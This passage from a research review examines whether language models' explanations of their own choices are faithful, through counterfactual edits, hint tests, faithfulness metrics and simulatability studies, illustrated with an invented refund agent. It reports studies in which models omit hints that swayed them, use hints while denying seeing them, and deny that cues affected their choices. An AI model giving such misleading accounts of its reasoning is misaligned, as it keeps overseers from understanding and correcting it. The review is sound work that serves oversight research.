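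They then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose an edit, imagine seeing the edited house in a new session, predict its own answer, and make the edit smaller or larger accordingly, trying at least five candidates before choosing. The model followed the plan, but validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and overshoot increased slightly. The model often mispredicted its own answers. In one case, it had priced a 10,000-square-foot house with five bedrooms and four bathrooms above $1.5 million, and predicted that it would price the same house below that at 9,500 square feet. The house was at or near the top of the range on every feature, so it was probably far from the boundary.

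Mayne and colleagues suggest that we should expect this, because training rewards a model for predicting text and solving problems but never for predicting what it would do in a separate session. They are less sure about newer training on long tasks, where knowing its own abilities might help a model plan. The experiment shows that these models failed under these prompts, but it leaves open whether language models could learn to do better.

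### Bigger models and more human-looking edits

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with ordinary text. The study tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether a film review was positive or negative and, in a second task, whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its answer would change. The largest Qwen model's edits changed its own answer 94% of the time on both tasks.

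Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate, averaged over tasks, model families and prompts. However, the increase levelled off at larger sizes. With the basic prompt on film reviews, Llama's flip rate rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. Extrapolating the average trend to larger models would therefore be a mistake.

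The study also had the model first list the words that had led to its answer, then change only those. To test whether the edits looked sensible to people, the researchers measured the share of changes that fell inside passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer. Listing the words first gave the highest share in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It also kept the text closest to the original in 15 of the 20. But it didn't reliably make the edits better at changing the model's answer. Compared with the basic prompt, the flip rate rose in 11 combinations and fell in nine, including both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. A supervisor who judged these explanations by eye would have preferred the ones that listed the words first, without getting a more accurate account of what led to the model's answer.

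Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. That may be so, but their test can't distinguish this from being better at the task in general. Changing "dull" to "engaging" will flip any competent reader's verdict, so a model can make that edit without knowing anything about itself. Madsen and colleagues likewise concede that a model could pass their test by imitating people well enough at both choosing and editing.

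The wording of the prompts makes this worse. In the basic film-review version, Kalyvas and colleagues tell the model that the review "was classified" as negative and ask for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts. The model doesn't see its earlier answer and can't know that it is the classifier. But wording may not matter much, since Madsen and colleagues found that asking Llama 2 what "you" would say, rather than what "a human" would say, had little effect on its counterfactuals. They take this as a sign of robustness, but we would also expect it if the model were answering both questions from general knowledge about people.

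A simple control would be to test each model's edits on other models. If the edits flip other models' choices just as often, they reflect general knowledge about film reviews. If they work best on the model that wrote them, they reflect information that model has about itself. Neither Mayne and colleagues nor Kalyvas and colleagues ran this control.

### Why the results differ so much between tasks

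Both studies asked for minimal edits, but one got flip rates above 90% while the other averaged 36% at best. Much of the difference comes from what counts as a small edit. Replacing a few words of praise with insults barely changes a review's length or subject, but it moves the sentiment, which is what the model is judging, from one extreme to the other. On the house data, the edit and the thing being judged are measured on the same scale, so a small edit is also a small step towards the boundary.

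Kalyvas and colleagues also couldn't check whether smaller edits would have worked, and they don't claim that the models' edits were the smallest possible. With the basic prompt, the largest Qwen model's edits to film reviews changed about 22% of the text, measured by edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. In a long review, that much text could include a dozen complaints about the film.

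Tasks also differ in how much general knowledge helps. A model can use it to identify words that are widely seen as positive, but not to find the exact age at which its own prediction for a person with an associate's degree changes to earning more than $50,000. This seems to be the main reason models do well on sentiment and badly on small edits to tables of numbers. It would also explain why Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its score, since knowing more about the housing market doesn't help a model find the point where its own prediction changes. But their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so they wouldn't have seen the steep improvement among small models.

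Another reason maths problems are hard is that the edit has to produce one exact number. In one example from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, a model had to rewrite a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25. It changed 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then got 26 when it solved its own version. Most of the models they tested produced valid edits of maths problems less than 10% of the time. Results also varied by task for the older models that Madsen and colleagues tested. Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon did badly on every task.

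An agent's decisions probably fall between film reviews and tables of house prices in how easily they can be predicted from general knowledge. That knowledge is enough to guess that a larger claim makes escalation more likely, but not to say whether this agent, with these instructions, would have escalated a $49 claim from a furious customer.

### One foil or several

A task with two possible answers has only one foil. When a model calls a review negative, "Why negative rather than positive?" and "Why negative rather than anything else?" are the same question, and any edit that changes the answer must produce the foil. Both tasks in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues and all three datasets in the study by Mayne and colleagues had only two possible answers, so their results don't show whether a model can tell one foil from another.

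The sentence task originally had the same three answers as the task Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues used. In their task, word overlap helped explain why the model didn't answer "neither", but hardly helped explain why it didn't answer "contradicts". Kalyvas and colleagues replaced both of those answers with "no", leaving only "yes" and "no". An edit that removed the overlap could therefore turn a "yes" into a "no" and pass the test, even if the question had been why the model didn't answer "contradicts".

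The refund agent has three actions, so the same thing could happen to the supervisor. She asks why it refunded rather than escalated, and it says it would have chosen differently if the order record had been missing. When she deletes the record, the agent asks for a receipt instead of escalating. The counterfactual therefore explains why the agent refunded rather than asked for a receipt, which is a different foil from the one she asked about.

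Two of the studies used tasks with more than two answers. Madsen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about short stories, and asked Llama 2 for an edit that would lead either to a particular other answer or to any other answer. Which request they used affected the results, though it made little difference in the two-answer tasks. This makes sense because several answers satisfy the open request, but only one satisfies the specific one. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues picked a target at random from the remaining labels and counted an edit as valid only if the model then gave that label. This is the right scoring rule for a contrastive question, although a random target may not be the alternative a person would ask about.

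### Newer models and possible remedies

These results come from fairly old models. Kalyvas and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested models released in 2024, and the newest model Mayne and colleagues tested, o3, dates from April 2025. The frontier models of 2026 seem to have no published results on this test, and their performance is hard to guess. They explained denied benefits well in Arunkumar V's study, but there they could read the rules, whereas nobody has written down a model's own decision boundary. Prediction tests, such as those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have also given more favourable results, but they don't ask the model to find the edit.

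*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (January 2026) is less encouraging. It describes an "overwhelming failure" of models to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual situation. Its remedy is to let the model call a fresh copy of itself on the changed input. The refund agent could then test the case of the $60 kettle before answering the supervisor, and could answer correctly without any insight into itself. It would still have to think of the right things to vary, and a supervisor could run the same experiments without asking the agent.

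Training might help too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the training carried over to a kind of test it hadn't included. DeepSeek-R1 70B failed at this step when it followed the six-step plan, so a model with this training might be able to find small edits that work. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when what it says about its behaviour in one session agrees with what it does in another. In principle, a model can earn that reward either by describing itself more accurately or by changing its behaviour to match the description. The supervisor might be happy with either, but if the agent's behaviour changes, she may not learn from its new explanations why the old version refunded the kettle.

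## Changing one factor and checking whether the explanation reports it

A self-generated counterfactual only tests reasons that the model proposes. An experimenter can instead choose a factor, add it to the input or remove it, see whether the model's choice changes, and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the agent refunds an upset customer for a kettle, but escalates the same complaint when she adds that her brother is a journalist. If the agent explains the escalation by saying that the customer was upset, the explanation misses what made the difference, because she was just as upset in the version where she got a refund.

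This design suits contrastive questions because, if the agent's choice changes between runs, the other choice can serve as the foil. The journalist brother helps explain why the agent escalated rather than refunded, but the two runs don't show whether he also helps explain why it escalated rather than asked for a receipt.

### Hints that change the answer

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team added cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer credited to an expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned the cues.

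*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) later tested models trained to reason at length before answering, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. By Young's account, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so an explanation's length is not evidence that it is complete.

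Young used 498 questions to test the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in their final answers. The answers may instead omit it just because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

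These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 changed answers in three ways. A keyword search gave 74.4%, the search combined with a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and a single judge that required the hint to be "load-bearing" in the reasoning gave 69.7%. For one model, the last two methods differed by 30.6 percentage points. A contrastive question calls for the judge's stricter standard, since a model can write "the user suggests B, but I'll work it out myself" and then answer B because of the suggestion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models used a hint while denying they had seen one.

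*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This could happen if a hint towards B leads the model to examine B more closely, find a good argument for it, and choose B because of that argument. Reporting the argument would then be accurate but incomplete. The same argument was available when the model saw no hint and answered A, so it doesn't explain why the model answered B this time.

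In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models answers suggested by a user or a "Stanford professor". The models were usually less likely to agree with the suggestion if they wrote out their reasoning first. When the professor suggested a wrong answer to a question that Qwen 2.5 7B had originally got right, the model agreed 84% of the time without reasoning and 21% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate instead rose with reasoning, from 16% to 25%.

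In the three open models the researchers studied more closely, reasoning that moved towards the suggested answer often contained contradictions, arithmetic errors or invented facts. On questions with no correct answer, it tended to leave out the trade-offs. An argument that omits the case for Q is a poor answer to "Why P rather than Q?", and the omission is hard to detect from the style, because the suggestion hardly changed the reasoning's length, vocabulary, sentence structure or sentiment.

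### Correlating influence with mention

Hint tests usually count only the cases in which the factor changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by mentioning everything. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) therefore also count the cases in which the factor made no difference. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a question, run the model again in a new session, and record whether its top answer changed (influence) and whether the new explanation contains the inserted word (mention). Each is scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. The phi-CCT (phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test) is the correlation between influence and mention over many insertions.

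In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B read that an older man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to judge whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It first gave a 99.8% probability to "neither", meaning the text didn't settle the matter. When the researchers made the building "greyish", it gave 93.8% to "follows". The contrastive effect of that word on "follows" rather than "neither" is about 9. Both of the model's explanations cited the sweeping, the first as a sign that the man might be outdoors and the second as implying that he was. He was sweeping in both versions, so the sweeping can't explain why the answer changed.

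To see how the score works, suppose the supervisor inserts one detail into each of 200 complaints. The numbers are invented.

| | Detail mentioned | Detail not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Detail changed the action | 30 | 10 |
| Detail did not change the action | 40 | 120 |

The phi-CCT multiplies the two cells in which influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the two in which they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

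phi-CCT = (30 × 120 − 10 × 40) / √(40 × 160 × 70 × 130) ≈ 0.42

The agent mentioned 75% of the details that changed its action and 25% of those that didn't. If both rates had been 75%, the score would have been 0, even though the agent would still have mentioned most of the details that changed its action. A score of 1 would mean that it mentioned every detail that changed its action and no others.

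### Long and short explanations

The phi-CCT doesn't reward a model for mentioning everything, but it can reward saying too little, because inserting random words rarely changes an answer. On one dataset that Siegel and colleagues used, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer.

Suppose that only 4 of the supervisor's 200 details change the agent's action, and that the agent still mentions 75% of those and 25% of the rest. Its score falls from 0.42 to 0.16, although its explanations are no worse. A more concise agent that mentions 1 of the 4 influential details and 2 of the other 196 scores 0.28. The supervisor would probably prefer the first agent, because the second leaves out 3 of the 4 details that changed its action. Siegel and colleagues saw this effect in Qwen, which scored higher when they told it to be concise than when they told it to be comprehensive.

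To fix this, they use a second measure, F-AUROC. They request explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned. The area under the curve runs from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about influence, to 1. Each share is a proportion of its own group, so the area doesn't depend on how rare influential words are. Asking for longer explanations raised both shares but didn't clearly make the models better at telling influential words from uninfluential ones.

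Larger models within a family did better on F-AUROC, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the tasks. Siegel and colleagues note that the tasks required ordinary common sense, so the most accurate way of deciding was probably also the one people would find most plausible. A capable model could then score well by writing plausible explanations, without knowing how it reached its own answer. They suggest testing models on tasks with several plausible ways to reach a solution, which would help to distinguish such knowledge from the ability to write plausible explanations.

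### From words to concepts

Self-explanations usually cite concepts such as a person's age or income, not single words, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time.

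Swapping the candidates' genders reduced the odds of choosing the younger candidate over the older one from 74:26 to 30:70, so being the woman had a contrastive effect of about 1.9 in the younger candidate's favour. None of the explanations mentioned gender. One for choosing the younger woman cited her problem-solving skills, and one for choosing the older woman cited her experience of life and work. The candidates' ages and skills did not change, so neither explains why the model's preference reversed.

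To apply this idea more widely, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to remove or alter each one. The causal effect of a concept is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the model's answers to the edited and original questions:

causal effect = Σ P(answer | edited) × ln[P(answer | edited) / P(answer | original)]

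The sum covers all possible answers, and the result is averaged over the edits to that concept. The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question.

Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to expose social bias and 30 medical exam questions, with 50 responses to each question. They used a statistical model that pooled information across questions.

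| | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the scores are too uncertain to rank the models. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on social bias runs from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing food, and asked about the long-term management of her condition. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations and always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

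Another question described a rich man and a poor man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and both GPT models explained that the men's behaviour was ambiguous. When the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, those two models often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. His behaviour was as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain why they had answered "undetermined" rather than naming him. Matton and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers made the models more cautious when a question contained the words "rich" and "low-income".

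The causal effect has a size but no direction, and it covers all the answers at once, so it is unsuitable for a question about a particular foil. In the earlier invented example, the agent was twice as likely to refund when the customer was angry as when the customer was calm, and also twice as likely to escalate. Removing the anger has a causal effect of about 0.63 by the formula above, mostly because the agent then asks for a receipt much more often. An explanation that cited the anger would therefore improve the agent's faithfulness score. But the anger has no contrastive effect on refunding rather than escalating, so the explanation would not help a supervisor who asked about that choice.

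### Cues that push in either direction

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measure the direction of a cue's influence. In their main task, a model chooses which of two groups of people to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They run each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring the first group, and with the same cue flipped to favour the second. The cues include a stated preference ("I personally would prefer to save..."), a claim about a survey, and three worked examples. They measure a cue's influence as the change it makes to the log odds of choosing the group it favours. With only two options, this is the same as the contrastive effect.

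Across five model families, the cues shifted choice rates by an average of 15 percentage points. On two other question sets, adapted from existing benchmarks, the averages were 17.7 and 12.3 points. Rerunning the choices without any cue shifted the rates by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

Some cues backfired, moving the model away from the group they favoured. Backfiring accounted for 17.7% of the statistically significant effects on the main task, and 75% of those for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. For example, GPT-5.2 favoured the young more strongly whether the user said they preferred saving the young or the old. A user's preference for the old can therefore be a reason why the model saved the young, and an explanation that only mentions the preference would leave out the direction of its effect.

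To test whether models can report such effects, the researchers followed up a sample of choices by asking whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence the model and, if so, whether it had affected the choice. In 78% of the trials from conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had any effect. This figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2, because cues rarely backfired with DeepSeek. When they did, DeepSeek said 92% of the time that the cue had affected its choice.

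The 78% figure probably overstates how often a denial was wrong about the individual choice. If a cue lowers the probability of saving the old from 42% to 30%, most of the choices to save the young would have been the same without it. The model is still wrong to deny that the cue changed the odds, and a discriminating reason has to change the odds.

The models' written reasoning was sometimes more informative than their answers to the follow-up question. When a cue backfired, the reasoning often included objections about fairness or discrimination, and Blandfort and colleagues suggest that the model overcorrects after objecting to the cue. If so, "I didn't want to favour a group just because you asked me to" would be a good contrastive explanation, provided the model added that this pushed it towards the other group. The follow-up question asked only whether the cue had an effect, so the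 78% doesn't measure how often models could have given the direction of the effect if asked.

### Training models to mention what mattered

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier approach to training, in which the researchers constructed the explanations themselves. They estimated which word had most influenced an answer, put it into a template, and trained the model on the result. They call these explanations pseudo-faithful because no truly faithful ones are available to train on.

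In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model on explanations it wrote itself. They inserted either a random word or a biased hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer 16 times. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The training reinforced explanations that scored higher than others in their group. Half the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so always or never mentioning them would have earned only half the available reward.

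The two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, started with phi-CCT scores near zero. After training on random words, they scored 0.536 and 0.404 on new questions from the same datasets. After training on biased hints, they scored 0.664 and 0.607, and the best score on datasets absent from training was 0.691. The paper reports these last three figures again for a different experiment, in which models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a hint had changed their answer. This may be a copying error, so the results for random words seem safer to rely on.

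Learning to predict influence didn't teach the models to report it. Models trained only on the yes-or-no question often gave generic explanations when asked why they had chosen an answer. Learning to report one kind of factor also didn't carry over well to another. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on biased hints, which Cheah and colleagues take as a sign that it had partly learned a general rule. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model transferred what it learned from hints to random words.

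The study also doesn't rule out a shortcut for biased hints. A model could learn to mention the teacher whenever its answer matched the teacher's suggestion. This would often earn the reward even if the model had no information about what it would have answered without the suggestion, but it wouldn't help with random words.

Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed each model's answers, and they didn't update this record as the model changed. The paper says in one place that the final explanations were scored against the trained model's current choices, and in another that they were scored against the original choices. If the original choices were used, the scores don't show how well the trained models explain their current choices.

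Training also made the explanations shorter, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues found no increase in copying from the question but warn that short explanations may leave out context that a human overseer needs. For example, the supervisor's agent could reliably mention the journalist brother but no longer mention the refund limit.

### What a mention establishes

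Checking whether a factor flipped the choice is a crude way to measure whether it mattered. As with self-generated counterfactuals, a detail can shift the odds greatly without changing the most probable action. A detail also counts as influential even if it only moves the odds of refunding rather than escalating from 51:49 to 49:51. An older version of the phi-CCT avoids this sharp cut-off by using the total change in the model's probabilities. The two versions usually gave similar scores on Siegel and colleagues' data, but those datasets contained few changes of intermediate size. Like Matton and colleagues' measure, the total change also doesn't distinguish one foil from another.

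Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their test also fails to detect factors like the missing receipt in the $400 coffee machine case, where another factor would have led to the same answer on its own. Rewarding the agent for mentioning only what changed the answer would teach it to leave such factors out.

An explanation can also mention a factor without saying that it influenced the model's behavior. Siegel and colleagues check whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so they count an explanation that calls the word irrelevant but miss one that uses a synonym. Matton and colleagues do better by having a language model judge whether the explanation presents the concept as influential.

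An explanation can pass both tests without answering a contrastive question. Suppose the agent explains its escalation by writing, "Her brother is a journalist, so I wanted to resolve this quickly." The brother did change the action, and the explanation cites him as an influence, so it passes both tests. But wanting a quick resolution favours a refund at least as much as an escalation. The supervisor could detect this problem by showing someone the explanation without the action and asking whether they would expect a refund or an escalation.

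## Predicting a model's other choices from its stated reasons

A supervisor can test an agent's explanation by asking someone to predict the agent's action from it, then checking the prediction. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict what a model does after reading its explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal with distinguishing two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's output on the input the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees that input, the output and the explanation, then predicts the model's output on a changed input.

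Counterfactual simulation suits contrastive questions better. If the agent says it refunded a $40 kettle because the amount was under its limit, an observer should expect it to escalate a refund request for a $60 kettle, which is over the limit. The explanation "The customer was upset and needed help" would not help the observer predict when the agent would escalate.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to language models' own explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Language models wrote the changed questions. Observers always had the explanation, so the study couldn't measure how well they would have predicted without it. Some questions were also poor tests of the explanation because they depended on beliefs it didn't mention. In one example, a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The observer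 must then predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which depends on what the model believes about dollar bills.

### Measuring the gain

Later studies have observers predict each answer both with and without the explanation. Suppose the supervisor writes 100 variants of the kettle complaint and asks a colleague to predict the agent's action on each. The colleague gets 70 right after seeing only what the agent did with the original complaint, and 82 right after also reading its explanation. The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

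normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = (0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.40

A rise from 90 to 94 would also score 0.40, because it removes 40% of the errors. A score of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. The score is a net figure, so the colleague might have corrected 12 predictions and made no correct ones wrong, or corrected 20 and made 8 correct ones wrong.

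### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues introduced this measure in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, they argue that hint tests no longer work because hints don't sway frontier models as they did older ones. This claim seems too strong, since Blandfort and colleagues found cues that shifted GPT-5.2's moral choices. But it is a good reason to want a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model.

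The researchers tested 18 models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and chose between two outcomes in traffic dilemmas. Each of the seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of cases. In the six datasets made from tables of records, each pair consisted of two existing records that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids absurd cases. When the researchers tried Matton and colleagues' method of changing one concept at a time, they got a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

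Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the model's answer to it, and predicted the answer to the second case with and without the explanation. These are the averages for five of the 18 models, including those with the smallest and largest gains:

| | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
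| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped predict the models' other choices, and the gains were statistically significant. Larger Qwen 3 models had larger gains, but proprietary models showed no clear trend, so we can't assume that newer and stronger models do better.

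Randomness in the models' answers limits how high these scores can go. To find the limit, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. Qwen 3 32B's explanations scored 35.6%, nearly half of the 77.8% maximum for that model. Gemma 3 27B's scored 34.9%, against a maximum of 91.0%.

I think this is the best evidence so far that self-explanations can carry contrastive information.

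A stated reason that correctly predicts when a model's choice will switch gives some information about what the choice depended on. In a task with two options, every switch is from the fact to the foil, so an explanation that predicts switches at least partly answers the contrastive question. An explanation containing only reasons that apply equally to both options couldn't predict them. The models also didn't choose the changed cases, so they couldn't pass the test by proposing an edit that would change anyone's answer.

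The results are consistent with models' failure to locate their own decision boundaries. An observer who knows that a short time in the job counts heavily can often predict that the model's decision will change without knowing the exact number of months at which it does.

### Explanations written by other models

Perhaps any sensible explanation of the same answer would have helped the observers just as much. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family, and these are the normalized gains:

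| | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, observers predicted a model's choices better from its own explanation than from a substitute, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. In one pair of cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time there, while Sonnet cited her low salary and junior position, given her age and degree. The employee in the second case had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both models' second answers correctly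 when they saw each model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they saw the other's.

Two models that give the same answer can therefore have different reasons for choosing it over the alternatives, and their explanations sometimes show this. But in each family, observers who saw another model's explanation still got 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what helped them was information that any competent model could have supplied, such as which facts about an employee usually matter.

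The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. They say models might be introspecting, or might have learned facts about themselves during training. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, so it can't come entirely from models rereading their own reasoning.

The advantage of self-explanations could also arise without the model observing its own decision process. A model that associates short tenure with leaving will use that association both when it predicts and when it explains. The substitute explanations don't rule this out, because the other models were explaining their own answers, not the first model's. The source of the advantage may not matter much to a supervisor, as long as the explanation identifies what the agent's choice depends on.

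### A traffic dilemma

One dilemma involved a self-driving car with failed brakes. If it continued ahead, it would hit a barrier and kill the four men in the car. If it swerved, it would kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead.

The paper's main text attributes the principle of "not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but in the full transcripts Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those words. GPT-5.2 made the same choice and gave a similar reason, that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, both models swerved, although neither had mentioned gender in its explanation.

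The principle favoured continuing in both versions, so it can't explain why the choice changed, though it may still have had some influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the principle adds 1 to the log odds of continuing, and that the victims' gender adds 2 when continuing kills men and subtracts 2 when it kills women. The log odds would be 3 in the original dilemma and −1 after the swap. The principle would then be a discriminating reason in the original choice, but a weaker one than gender. An observer who knew only about the principle would predict the second choice wrongly. To measure the principle's effect, the researchers would have to keep the victims the same and change which group the car would hit if it continued. Each model also answered each version only once, so chance might have affected the results.

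The researchers call an explanation egregiously unfaithful if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases across the ten models for which they list rates, with the highest rates in the smallest models. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures include cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, so they don't quite measure how often explanations misled the observers.

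Explanations were least useful on the traffic dilemmas, where the average normalized gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, so observers would have predicted better without its explanations.

Sometimes a model said it had no reason for its choice. In a dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote, "I select Case 1 arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose." If the options were tied, this is the right answer to the contrastive question. The test can't confirm that they were tied, because that would require running the same dilemma many times.

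### Human observers

That study used only language models as predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer.

Explanations raised prediction accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. With 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of related question, a difference this small could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A supervisor in the same position would feel much more confident that she understood the agent, but would barely improve at predicting its choices.

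The participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the related question, but not when that question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. One participant complained that the explanation contained the phrase "if all conditions align", which was no use once a condition had changed. Others abandoned a correct guess because of a detail in the explanation that sounded convincing but had no bearing on the model's next answer.

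Language models gained much more from the explanations than the human participants did. The weaker of the two language-model judges improved by about 30 percentage points on average, and the stronger by about 15. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations that help language models may therefore not help a human supervisor.

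### Different kinds of explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared reasoning written before an answer with explanations written after it. Three small open models answered questions about encyclopaedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted the models' answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning written before the answer increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written afterwards increased it by 3 to 4.5.

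The researchers also tried quoting the sentence that had most influenced the model's answer, which they found by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect. This raised the share by 10 to 17 points. An outside measurement of influence therefore helped the observer more than the model's own explanation after the fact, which is the kind a supervisor gets by asking an agent why it did something.

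These results are weaker evidence about the model's reasons than they seem. The second question usually asked for a different piece of information, so the model's reasons for its first answer often had little to do with its second. According to the paper's description of the method, the observer saw the passage, but the prompts printed in the paper don't include it. If the observer didn't have the passage, the reasoning may have helped mainly by supplying facts. Llama 3's reasoning also raised the share by an average of 18 points when the observer was predicting other models' answers, compared with 24 points when it was predicting Llama 3's own. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

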